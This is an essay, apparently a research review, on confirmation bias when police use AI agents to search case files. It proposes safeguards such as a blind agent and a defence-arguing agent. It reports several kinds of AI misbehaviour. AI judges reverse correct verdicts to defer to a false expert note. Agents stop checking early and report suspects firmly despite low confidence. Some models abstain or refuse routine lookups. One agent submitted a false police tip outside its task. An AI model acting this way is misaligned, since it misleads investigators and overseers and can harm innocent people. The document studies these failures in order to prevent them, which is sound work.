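Summaries of medical records have similar omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that looks for them in hospital summaries written by a language model. The program proposed ten possible omissions in each of 25 summaries, and two doctors independently judged whether each one mattered. Both doctors confirmed at least one in 24 of the 25 summaries. They often disagreed, though. Of the 250 proposed omissions, 141 were judged to matter by at least one doctor, but only 71 by both.

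A detective deciding whether a missing item mattered would face the same difficulty, and he may already suspect somebody. The medical summaries were meant to give a neutral account of a patient's stay. But a summary that answers a question about one suspect might omit more of the evidence about other people. None of these studies tested that, and doing so would require police files whose exculpatory items are already known.

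### Officers without the software

An officer working alone would also miss most of Pinner's 40,000 messages. In a survey by Cellebrite, which sells software for extracting phone data, nearly 70% of investigators said they lacked time to review all the digital data in their cases. During a year-long trial in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of body-camera footage. Mustafa and Husain write that those officers said prosecutors and other investigators often could not view it.

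People also leave things out of what they write. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, the most common discrepancy was a missing fact. Clinicians also dropped hedges, for example by turning "I think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. Musa's objection also applies to a detective with a highlighter, who will mark the gun, the sweatshirt and the car too.

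A fair test would therefore compare the software with what officers find in the time they have. But a tool can find more exculpatory evidence than an officer would and still leave him with a more one-sided view of the case. Suppose a file contains ten items that point to Tagg and ten equally strong items that point away from him. An officer who has time to read a fifth of the file, chosen without regard to Tagg, finds about two of each. If he instead uses the software to ask questions about Tagg's guilt, he finds nine of the incriminating items and four of the exculpatory ones.

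He now has twice as much exculpatory evidence as before. But if each item changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, the five extra incriminating items multiply the odds of guilt by about 7.6. Someone who started out 50% sure of guilt would end up 88% sure, whereas the whole file would have left him at 50%. These numbers are invented, and an officer reading the file himself is seldom so even-handed. Because more exculpatory evidence can still come with a shift toward guilt, a comparison should count exculpatory and incriminating items separately.

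Defence teams can use the same software to look for exculpatory evidence. Marc Caudel, a private investigator who has worked with innocence organisations and public defenders, has begun testing Longeye and similar tools, and thinks they could help the defence find useful items in large disclosures. Longeye offers public defenders a discount. Allometric told The Record that a public defender's office was among the seven jurisdictions piloting its product. JusticeText, which transcribes and searches body-camera and interrogation footage, was built for defence lawyers.

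Police could ask the questions a defence lawyer would ask. Closure can suggest alternative theories and suspects after examining the evidence. Anchorage's police chief, Sean Case, told Axios that this helps detectives "tighten up loose ends" before trial and reduces surprises in court. Detectives may respond to these suggestions by dropping a weak case or by preparing an answer to the defence, and the software cannot determine which they do. A detective who asked for alternatives before applying for a warrant would still have time to act on them.

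Defence lawyers use their own tools later, usually after a charge, and can search only what the prosecution hands over. Tagg's lawyer might find message B in minutes if she had the download of Pinner's phone. But if the police never read the message, they may have listed the download among the unused material as "phone, 40,000 messages", and she would have to persuade a prosecutor or a judge that the download was worth having.

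## Confirmation bias in AI agents

When an AI agent searches Dale Pinner's phone, it chooses the searches that a detective would otherwise choose himself, and each choice depends on what the earlier searches returned. If the agent starts from the theory that Owen Tagg burgled the flat, that theory can shape dozens of searches before the detective sees an answer.

Confirmation bias in an AI agent is a pattern in what it does, such as which records it requests and how much weight it gives them. This definition applies whether or not language models hold beliefs. Researchers can measure the pattern by changing the theory the agent is given while keeping the evidence the same.

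### How an investigating agent works

An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as a query to a database of number plates. The software runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads before proposing the next step. The loop ends when the model writes its answer or reaches its time limit. The model's early guesses usually stay in the text it reads, so they can influence every later step and the answer.

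In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) studied how AI agents investigate crimes. They simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and generated the phone, bank, court, firearm and number-plate records that real residents would leave. They then staged incidents and gave 16 language models 20 minutes per task to query the records. In five of the tasks, the models had to identify who was responsible for a crime (three shootings, a bombing and an abduction) using only the records available in the first minutes afterwards.

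No model named the right person in any of the five staged crimes. Of the 80 attempts, 53 accused only innocent people, 26 ended with the model declining to answer, and one produced no answer. Some of the crimes left too few records to identify anyone, so the lack of correct answers may mean only that the tasks were hard. The 53 false accusations are more worrying, because the instructions encouraged the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Each model tried each task only once.

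A detective can introduce a theory of guilt through the goal they give an AI agent, for example by asking case-file software only for what connects Owen Tagg to the crime. Calder and colleagues list 15 tasks that language models could do for British police, including finding passages in different witness statements that corroborate each other and identifying which elements of an offence a statement has not covered. Both of these tasks help to build a case. The list, which is only meant to be indicative, does not include finding contradictions between statements.

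An agent has to narrow down a city's records to search them, and its first theory determines how. After a street shooting, Claude Fable 5.1 considered only phones that had contacted the network while the shots were being fired. The gunman's phone had disconnected a minute earlier, so this filter removed him. The agent then searched only among the remaining people and never revisited the filter. In the burglary, a face search could exclude the man with the limp in one step, because an agent working from a candidate list will not investigate him unless his photograph is on it.

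The theory then affects which records the agent requests about the remaining people. Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 ranked their shooting suspects partly by whether they owned guns, had criminal records or left the area afterwards. In the school shooting, these criteria favoured armed adults who had left, but the gunman was a student who died at the scene. Neither model systematically tested innocent explanations for a suspect's presence. An agent investigating Tagg this way would find his old theft conviction and his address near the chemist's, and might never check his sister's router.

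An agent can also misread a result it has already retrieved. In one task, a guilty man reported his partner missing. His phone had stayed at home, but cameras had recorded his car moving around the city. Opus 5 retrieved the camera records but accepted his story and reported that the household's vehicles had not moved. Because of a staging error, the phone kept making calls while he was out, which made his story more convincing.

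Designers also choose when an agent stops. In early runs without a time limit, several models spent an hour or more on one task, listing more candidates and repeating queries without settling on an answer. A time limit prevents this, but an agent that runs out of time can report only the theory it has at that moment. An agent that stops as soon as it finds a plausible suspect may never check that person's alibi.

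An AI agent's doubts can be left out of its final report. The two Claude models named suspects in the shootings even where their notes recorded low confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol described its candidates as investigative leads, then submitted their names as the answer to who had done it. A detective who read only that answer would not know that the model had described them as leads.

The four models in OpenAI's GPT-6 series abstained on all five crimes, accounting for 20 of the 26 abstentions. Semenov and Dorofeev suggest that these models may be better at recognising weak evidence, but may also tend to refuse. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to say where a certain person lived, which most of the other models worked out. An agent that avoids false accusations by abstaining this often would also give police fewer correct leads.

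### Agents on sale in 2026

Most of the AI that detectives use is not agentic in this sense. Closure's chief executive told Axios that its tools are meant to find material for people to verify, not to automate decisions. Longeye's founder says it relies entirely on the detective's own work, according to the Indiana Lawyer. A few products do more on their own.

| Product | What it does by itself | What it leaves to people | Intended users |
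|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis (Cellebrite) | Works through phone downloads, call records and documents, and suggests next steps | Asking the questions and approving each finding | State and local agencies in North America, in early access |
| CoAnalyst360 (Penlink) | Breaks an objective into steps and keeps working on it as new information arrives | Judgement, verification and decisions | Law enforcement |
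| CLEAR Investigate (Thomson Reuters) | Plans and runs a series of searches of records and the web, then writes a report | Ambiguous matches and final decisions | Corporate risk and fraud staff |
| Bobbi (Salesforce) | Answers questions from the public and helps people log cases | Serious offences and some other queries | Three British police forces |

Cellebrite describes agentic AI as working through evidence "autonomously within defined guardrails". Its product manager Justin Tolman, writing in Forensic Focus' *AI For Investigations* (2026), says that the investigator still asks the questions and signs off every finding. Both statements can be true, but approving findings does not show the investigator which searches the agent never ran.

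Tolman also quotes a financial investigator, Bruce Keeble, who had spent months working out who was involved in a failed stock-market flotation. Genesis produced the same information in minutes, and Keeble said this "helped validate our original findings". But the agreement is weak corroboration if Genesis used the same evidence, and even weaker if Keeble's team had given it their theory.

Penlink's *CoAnalyst360 and the Shift From Generative to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent can find connections that an investigator did not think to ask about. One of those connections might clear the suspect, but the agent may also keep pursuing an objective that assumed the wrong suspect. Purcell, in *CLEAR Investigate*, says the Thomson Reuters product highlights inconsistencies and refers uncertain matches to a human reviewer, which would help when a record lists only "John Smith, New York".

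Bobbi is an agent that acts alone but doesn't investigate anyone. Salesforce (2025) announced that Thames Valley, Humberside, and Hampshire and Isle of Wight police were using it, and that it had resolved 82% of queries in its first week without an officer. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) describes the British government's broader plans for a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop, pilot and scale up police AI, which could include agents that investigate.

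AI agents outside the police can also give them false leads. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the website's records marked the tip as spam and that it never reached detectives. An AI agent that read incoming tips for the police might treat a similar tip as independent corroboration.

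### Sycophancy and missing information

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, even when the evidence points the other way. A detective may not be able to tell it apart from a lack of information. Suppose he tells an agent that Tagg is the burglar, and the agent agrees. If it agreed only because nobody had uploaded the router log that points away from Tagg, uploading the log should help. But if the agent had read the log and agreed anyway, more evidence might make no difference.

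Running the agent on the same file with and without the detective's theory can separate confirmation bias from other errors. If the agent wrongly names Tagg both times, the theory did not cause the error, and the likely explanation is missing evidence or bad reasoning. If it names him only when given the theory, the theory caused the error. Models vary from run to run, so a fair test repeats each version several times.

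### One false note

In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues ran a test of this kind on AI agents that check other agents' work. Developers use these "judges" because there is too much work for people to check. The judge reads a record of what the first agent did and can also open its files, run its code or query its database, so it should be able to rely on evidence instead of opinion.

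The test used about 980 finished tasks from five datasets, which covered reorganising files, changing databases, researching questions on the web, working at the command line and fixing software bugs. An automatic check had established whether each task succeeded. Four models judged the tasks: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Each model judged every task three times, and the majority decided its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with one sentence added. It claimed, without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed or succeeded, whichever contradicted the model's verdict. Where the model had been right, the claim was false, and any change of verdict was harmful.

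By the researchers' summary, the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The overall rates below follow from their counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |

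The last column shows the results when notes appeared only where the judge had been right. Opus 4.7 went from the most accurate judge without notes to the least accurate with them. The share of correct verdicts that judges changed also varied between datasets. Qwen3 changed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts (77%) on database tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 changed only 3% on bug fixes. Sonnet 4.6 had written those fixes itself, and the researchers suspect it may favour its own work.

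A panel of three AI models then compared each harmful change with the same judge's work without the note. It attributed 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's to what the researchers call over-trust, in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. In one task, an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200 and found them correct, but wrote that it deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. The two smaller models more often invented a reason to agree with the note or stopped searching too soon. These percentages are approximate, partly because Opus 4.7 was on the panel and helped classify its own mistakes.

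A judge that stops checking too soon is the closest parallel to an investigator who leaves an alibi unchecked. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built a toy version with 12 rows and analysed that instead. The judge ran 30 checks when it had no note about the work, compared the toy version with the real database and found the problem, but when given a note that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 checks and dismissed the sample data as a minor concern.

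The two Claude models were more likely to make a harmful change the longer they investigated, while the two smaller models were less likely to. These correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.27 in absolute value. The researchers did not control how long a judge worked, so difficult tasks may have both taken longer and left more room for doubt. Still, the result suggests that telling such an agent to look harder may not be enough.

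On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure were more likely to overturn a correct pass than false notes of success were to overturn a correct fail. On web research, for example, the rates were 53% and 14%. Bug fixing was the exception, at 21% and 36%.

The researchers also varied the wording of notes in a separate test, in which Sonnet 4.6 had to mark the kinds of error in failed work. They measured how often a note led it to mark a kind of error it had previously left unmarked. This happened 46% to 65% of the time when the note asserted that the error was there, compared with 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect (80%), followed by those attributed to an automated checker (54%) and an earlier AI judge (38%). "Definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". In the main pass-or-fail test, even a remark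 by someone who admitted having only skimmed the work overturned about 11% of correct verdicts across the four judges, compared with 31% for the confident expert.

### Four remedies and their cost

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The first was a line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The second was a checklist that made it cite specific evidence for each requirement. The third was a short guide to careful checking, drawn from its own past runs. The fourth was a second pass that overturned a "fail" if the judge had not cited a specific failure.

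A note can also correct a verdict that the judge would otherwise have got wrong. The table therefore gives both the share of right verdicts that the note made wrong and the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected. In these runs, the rates without a remedy were 18% and 30%.

| Remedy | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction | 5% | 12% |
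| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Guide from past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% |

The instruction worked best and added no running cost, but it removed more than half of the corrections. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the judge is right on its own. If the judge is right in 75 of 100 cases, the instruction saves about ten correct verdicts (13% of 75) and loses four or five corrections (18% of 25). If the judge is right in only 50, the instruction saves about six or seven verdicts and loses nine corrections. The two effects balance when the judge is right about 58% of the time. This calculation assumes, as in the experiment, that every note contradicts the judge.

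Some of the lost corrections were not worth keeping. Across the four judges, about a third of the helpful changes came from a check that the judge had skipped before. In one case, a website blocked both runs from a page, but only the judge with the note looked for an archived copy, which showed that the agent's claim was false. In the remaining cases, the judge reconsidered evidence it already had or deferred to a note that happened to be right.

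The checklist's weak result matters for police tools that attach citations to their answers, because the Claude judges usually had the right evidence already and requiring them to cite it did little to prevent wrong verdicts. The instruction may also work less well in practice, since the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note it had to counter.

### From a false note to "the suspect has been identified"

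The experiment involved software, databases and web research, with no suspects or witnesses. Several assumptions must hold for its results to predict how an agent would behave if a detective gave it the burglary file, which states that police have identified Owen Tagg as the suspect.

The agent would very probably encounter a statement like the note. "The suspect has been identified" is an assertion, has no hedge, and implies that someone competent made the identification. All three features made notes more influential. Omitting that software produced the match, as the bank investigator did in Kimberlee Williams's case, could make the statement more influential still, since Sonnet 4.6 gave more weight to experts than to automated checkers. Notes had the most effect when they appeared in the judge's standing instructions, somewhat less in a message from the user, and about half as much within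 the record of the work. A theory stated in the detective's question may therefore influence the agent more than a sentence deep in the file would.

The statement would also have to be weaker evidence than the agent assumes. The experimental note had no evidence behind it, but a detective may have a good reason for naming someone. If a neighbour who knows Tagg well saw him leave the flat, the agent should become more confident of his guilt. But if "identified" refers only to a face search the agent already knows about, the word should not change its estimate, because the agent would be counting the same match twice. The share of verdicts that changed in the experiment therefore cannot predict the share of police cases that would go wrong.

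Another assumption is that agents defer at least as readily when the evidence is ambiguous. This is plausible because an agent can explain away an alibi more easily than a count of 200 records. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges are easier to sway when the work is harder to verify, but they did not measure how hard each dataset was to verify.

The tendency to condemn is the finding least likely to carry over to investigations. A judge can find some fault in almost any long piece of work, so a note claiming failure can lead it to look for one. A model may respond differently when the answer would accuse a person. In the Allentown simulation, GPT-6 Astra refused to identify people at a protest because of the political sensitivity, and made no queries before refusing.

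The simulation also shows that agents do not always defer and can reject a witness's false story. In one task, a hoaxer phoned the police to report an armed man breaking into a house. The prompt repeated his false account, but 15 of the 16 models checked it against the records and correctly identified the caller as responsible, and the other abstained. However, the prompt presented the account as a caller's report, whereas Brown and colleagues' note presented an expert's finished conclusion. The question, which asked who was "behind this incident", may also have hinted that the caller was lying.

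In the experiment, Opus 4.7 changed its correct verdicts more than three times as often as Sonnet 4.6, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Anthropic has released several models since those two, and a police product may use a different one with its own instructions.

Researchers are starting to study related problems in criminal cases. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a "guilty bias" in models that predict court judgments, and tries to counter it with an agent that argues for the defence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses mystery stories, and one of its prompts names a suspect and asks a model for incriminating reasons. A direct comparison is still needed, in which an agent gets the same police file with and without the sentence saying that police have identified the suspect.

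## Building tools that look for evidence against the theory

Instructions to keep an open mind have weak and uneven effects on detectives and on AI agents. Software can instead run certain searches in every case, whatever the detective or the agent believes about the suspect. The design proposed here builds on the disconfirming search and has six parts: a label on each lead, a table comparing theories with the evidence, checks before a warrant is drafted, an agent that isn't told who the suspect is, an agent that argues for the defence, and a list of open contradictions. Each part targets a way investigations have lost exculpatory evidence. Most of the experiments that support the design come from outside policing.

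### Disconfirming searches

A disconfirming search is one that someone chooses because its result could rule the suspect out, such as asking Owen Tagg's sister for her router log. Searching Dale Pinner's messages for links between Tagg and the stolen laptop does not qualify, even though it happens to return a message that helps Tagg.

A detective who lists two other possible burglars learns nothing new about Tagg by doing so. An on-screen disclaimer that a face match is only a lead also adds no evidence to the file, and officers have made wrongful arrests despite such warnings.

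To tell how strongly a search could count against the theory, the detective can write down beforehand how probable each result is if the suspect is guilty and if he is innocent. Suppose that 60% of guilty burglars and 40% of innocent lookalikes have an old theft conviction. A clean record, the best result Tagg could get from a records check, would then cut the odds of his guilt by a third. If an alibi check finds a record supporting the alibi for 60% of innocent suspects and 3% of guilty ones, as in the earlier example, finding one divides the odds by 20. Software could rank possible searches by how much they could lower the odds of guilt and run the strongest first.

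A search that sounds like an attempt to prove guilt can still produce evidence against the theory. If the suspect was far away, for example, checking whether their phone was near the flat could reveal that. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Failing to Falsify* about Wason's number puzzle, in which a test that fits a person's guess can still refute it.

Researchers gave eleven language models a puzzle about finding a hidden number rule and counted how often each model tested numbers that its current guess ruled out. One reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, did this in about one test in eight. Models that did it more often also found the rule more often. Prompts borrowed from psychology, such as telling the model to try an opposite example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. However, every test in the puzzle returned a truthful answer, which witnesses and databases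 don't always give.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested models on something closer to a case file. Each question came with 19 to 29 short invented documents, which the model had to search and open itself. Sometimes the user also suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it.

The suggestion made models lose contrary evidence at different stages. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, mainly because its searches stopped returning documents that supported the right answer. Qwen3-Next's searches usually still returned them, but it opened them much less often, and its accuracy fell by 34 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened them about as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. The suggestion had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

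Xiao and Yu then told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, but MiniMax M2.5's fell by 10.5, even though it opened more of the contrary documents. A police force that relied on such an instruction would need to test it again whenever the vendor changed the model.

### A label that stays with the lead

Two of the police departments that investigated Kimberlee Williams could not tell that software had identified her. A label on the lead would record who ran the search, when, on which image and against which database, along with the full candidate list and the scores. Every later item would list the items it came from. If the police showed a witness a lineup because of the search, the lineup record would list the search as its source.

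The software should store a label inside each record showing where the evidence came from, because people drop covering notes when they forward an email. It could then warn a detective when two pieces of evidence come from the same place. If somebody retypes a name into another system, the label is lost. That system should mark the origin as unknown and treat the item as a copy of the existing lead until an officer shows that it has a separate source.

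The known cases are a strong argument for the label, but nobody has tested whether it prevents mistaken arrests. The record-keeping is feasible. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a working program for building arguments from documents that stores the source of every claim and piece of evidence. The program also keeps an unchangeable copy of what it extracted, so an analyst can reject an item without erasing it. Only four experts tried the program, and none was a detective.

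### A table of theories against evidence

The table lists theories in columns and evidence in rows, as in the analysis of competing hypotheses. In each cell, the detective estimates how probable the item is if that theory is true. The software multiplies each theory's estimates by its starting probability and shows how likely each theory now is. After a face search, one column must always represent someone the search did not return.

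The table helps keep contrary evidence from being given too little weight. An item that is equally probable under every theory does not affect the result.

The evidence for such tables is mixed. In the USS Iowa experiment, Cheikes and colleagues tested an older version of the table, which scored each item from −2 to +2 and had no rule for combining the scores. They measured how closely people's ratings of new evidence followed their existing beliefs. Among people without experience as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without the table and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without the table and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Each group had only five to seven people. The table also did not make people more willing to move away from their first theory.

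Probability theory supplies the missing rule for combining scores, but no experiment has tested whether detectives can estimate probabilities well. The software should accept a range for each cell and show whether the conclusion changes within that range.

A language model could propose the figures, under *GroundWork*'s sensible rule that nothing the model proposes enters the argument until a person accepts it. The model should also receive every item in full at the start. When models in Xiao and Yu's experiment opened documents one at a time, putting the document with the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points. When they received all the evidence at once, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This may not hold for a real police file, which is far longer than those sets of documents.

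### Checks before the warrant draft

Police lost exculpatory evidence in several known cases because they did not ask whether the suspect could have been there, did not compare the suspect's body with the offender's, or did not wait for the laboratory. The software should refuse to draft a warrant application until the file answers four questions:

1. Where was the suspect at the time of the crime, according to a record or a person the suspect did not choose?
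2. Could the suspect have travelled from there to the scene in time?
3. Do the suspect's height, build, scars, tattoos and other features fit every description of the offender?
4. Which forensic results are still outstanding?

Each answer needs a source, or a reason why nobody could get one. The draft application would then include the answers automatically. The investigator in Robert Dillon's case left out of his application a search of plate readers that found nothing. Under this rule, he would have had to delete a paragraph to do that. The rule would also remove the advantage that *Franks* gives an officer who never looks, because the judge would read that he had not looked.

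Investigation tools need to handle empty search results carefully. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied AI agents that decide whether a computer security alert is harmless or needs a human analyst. They compared five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning. When searches returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the alerts from real attacks, because the agents treated an empty search as evidence that nothing had happened.

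A police tool could make the same mistake against a suspect by treating a failed alibi search as a sign of guilt. It should therefore record whether the search could have found an alibi. For example, if an employer has no door log for anyone that day, the lack of an entry for the suspect is not evidence either way.

The known cases support these checks better than any other part of the design, but no trial has measured their effect. The checks can also harm innocent people, because asking an employer where an employee was reveals that police are interested in that person.

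### An agent that does not know the suspect

Brown and colleagues found that a false note from a supposed expert led the judging agents they tested to reverse many correct verdicts. The design therefore includes a second agent that reads the evidence without learning whom the police suspect, so it cannot defer to their theory. It writes its own account of the crime, describes the offender and lists what is missing. The detective then compares this account with the case against the suspect.

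*Artificial Organisations* (2026) recommends restricting access to documents in the software itself, because an agent cannot consult a document it cannot open, whatever its instructions. Telling the agent to ignore the suspect's name would be a weak safeguard.

Removing the name is not enough either. Once police suspect Tagg, they collect his phone records, his old convictions and his neighbours' opinions of him. An agent that received 300 pages about "Person C" and two pages about everybody else could guess the theory. The software can use the source labels to withhold everything that police collected because of the lead. The agent would get the camera footage, the shoe print and the neighbour's account of a man with a limp, but nothing from the inquiry into Tagg.

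There is fairly good evidence that an agent should not review its own work. In the security study, one method had the agent criticise and revise its own decision, which corrected 16 errors but made 79 right decisions wrong. Another had it write and answer questions to check its decision, which corrected 25 errors but made 132 right decisions wrong. Xiao and Yu also found that a history of failed work can make an agent less likely to switch to a productive line of inquiry. Qwen3-Next always switched when it started fresh, but only 23.5% of the time after ten steps down a dead end. After a history of the same length about unrelated matters, it switched 87% of the time. The effect on most other models was much smaller.

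Having a model review its work in a new session may add little by itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had models look for them. Models did not do significantly better in a new session than in the session that had produced the work. One review by the same model in a new session and one by a different company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model in new sessions. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

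Two agents can also miss the same thing for the same reason. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) points out that separate agents with no shared history may still have similar training data or both receive incomplete instructions. A blind agent cannot find a bus recording that nobody collected, but it can notice that the file contains no recordings from buses.

The suspect's name has to be reintroduced at some point. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for tracing faults in heavy-vehicle software, in which a separate agent handled the theory of the person who reported the fault. That agent ran in six of twelve cases, and its theory reached the final top three every time. In one case, the agent was the only source of an explanation that the experts accepted. A detective's theory may also be right, so the table should show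 it alongside the blind agent's account.

### An agent that argues for the defence

People have also tried using a "devil's advocate" to counter investigators' biases, and the Innocence Project's *What Is Cognitive Bias and How Does It Contribute to Wrongful Conviction* lists the role among possible protections. In a police tool, a language model would play the role in every case. It would read the whole file, including the suspect's name, argue that the suspect is innocent, and list the records that could prove it.

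The most direct evidence comes from *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, published in September 2026. It concerns predicting court judgments, not investigating crimes. The models read descriptions of the alleged facts, which mostly follow the prosecution's account, so the models tend to predict guilt.

The system, called OBJECTION, works through three questions in order: whether the act met the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the person was responsible for it. At each step, the model gives a first judgment. The same model, instructed to act as a defence lawyer, then writes a rebuttal that must cite the facts of the case. Finally, the model judges again, and the process ends early if the defence succeeds.

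The main measure is the false guilty rate, the share of acquitted defendants whom the system predicts to be guilty. The researchers also measured the share of guilty defendants it predicts to be innocent. Their main test used 3,412 real judgments from South Korean courts, including 2,121 acquittals.

| System | Acquitted people predicted guilty | Guilty people predicted innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system trained for the task | 82.9% | 50.1% |
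| Qwen-2.5-7B, same steps, no defence agent | 84.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reviewing its own answer | 86.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% |

The headline result is the fall from 82.9% to 16.7%, but the model also cleared nearly a third of the guilty. The likelihood ratio accounts for both kinds of error. Without the defence agent, Qwen predicted guilt for 90% of guilty people and 84.5% of acquitted ones, a ratio of 1.07, so its prediction was almost worthless as evidence. With the defence agent, the ratio was 4.1.

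The second agent's role seems to matter. On a smaller set of cases with synthetic acquittals, the model wrongly predicted guilt 23.2% of the time with the defence agent, 38.8% with no second agent, and 56.4% with a neutral critic in the defence agent's place. A general request to check the reasoning may therefore be worse than no second agent.

The result varied with the model. On the Korean cases, the false guilty rate fell from 90% to 30% for Gemma 2 but rose from 37% to 46% for Llama 3.1. Among commercial models, it fell from 59.7% to 58.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 76.8% to 62.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the gain on a current one could be larger or smaller. When the defence agent was added to the system already trained to recognise innocence, the system cleared almost everyone, including 99.6% of the guilty.

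A court's description of the facts is also very different from a police file. OBJECTION could reinterpret facts already in that description, such as two calls to the police by a man who was holding down an attacker, but it could not request missing evidence such as a router log. Many of the acquittals depended on self-defence or on whether an unpaid debt amounted to fraud, whereas the main danger after a face search is that police have the wrong person.

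The South Korean study suggests that a model can write useful defence arguments. Working investigators scored its arguments in 50 cases at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and at 4.86 for sticking to the facts. Those arguments should go to a person. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that models debating each other can grow more certain without becoming more correct, so agreement between the defence agent and the investigating agent should not count as corroboration.

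### A list of open contradictions

The last part is a list of facts in the file that do not fit the case against the suspect. The neighbour's description of a limping man would go on Tagg's list. A detective could respond to an entry with an explanation but could not delete it. The list would go to his supervisor, the prosecutor and, once the suspect is charged, the defence.

This addresses both discounting and failure to disclose, because other people will see the evidence the detective dismissed and his reason for dismissing it. In England and Wales, the list would also help a disclosure officer describe material that might otherwise appear as "statement, 2 pages".

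Such a list is useful because models tend to write conclusions that are firmer than their evidence. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested models on the files of accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model had to request evidence and then either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name what was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right cause in 84% of cases, but in 91% of its answers it presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases in which the official investigators had been unable to determine the cause.

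Bi and colleagues trained a small model on examples in which an investigator marked each theory as open, favoured or weakened and named the next check that could separate the theories. Training cut its rate of overstatement from 97% to 35%. But the model became too cautious. It left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open but closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. After further training that rewarded only the correct decision on whether to close a case, it closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the undetermined cases open.

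Police may dislike a list that shows the defence where the case is weakest. They already have a duty to disclose most of what would be on it, so the list mainly makes that material easier to find. Some officers might respond by recording less, so the software should build the list from the original records and not from officers' notes about them.

### A complete system for security alerts

The security study includes the closest test of several of these parts working together. Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, a system in which one agent plans the investigation and another runs the searches. After the planner commits to a proposed decision, a separate adversary challenges it, and a judge either decides or sends the planner back for more evidence. All of them use a ledger that they can add to but cannot rewrite.

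AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks, while the best of the five ordinary methods missed 40.4%. It sent 18.4% of alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. By the study's figures, that is about 229 of 1,247 alerts, of which about 218 were real attacks, so nearly all the extra work was worthwhile. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and made no correct ones wrong.

The test was easier than it appears from these numbers. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Anyone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms by flagging every alert from those two rules. The agents did not know it, so the comparison between them is still informative, but a police file has no such shortcut.

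AIDA's judge requires stronger evidence to close a security alert than to escalate it, because closing one too early lets an attacker in. A police tool should instead require stronger evidence to support an arrest than to drop a suspect, because naming a suspect too early can put an innocent person in jail.

### A fraud case

Suppose that at 2.10 p.m. on 14 May, a woman with a false driving licence withdraws £4,800 from somebody else's account at a building society in Derby. Police run a frame from the camera through a face search of custody photographs. The top match is Carol Venn, who lives about 90 miles away in Hull, followed by Dawn Pryce, of Leicester.

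The starting figures come from Tagg's case, where the top candidate has a 45% chance of being the offender. If Pryce has a 2% chance, that leaves 53% for somebody lower on the list or not in the database.

The teller picks Venn from a lineup. A fraud bulletin from another building society also names Venn, but the label shows that the bulletin's writer copied the result of the same face search, so the bulletin isn't separate support.

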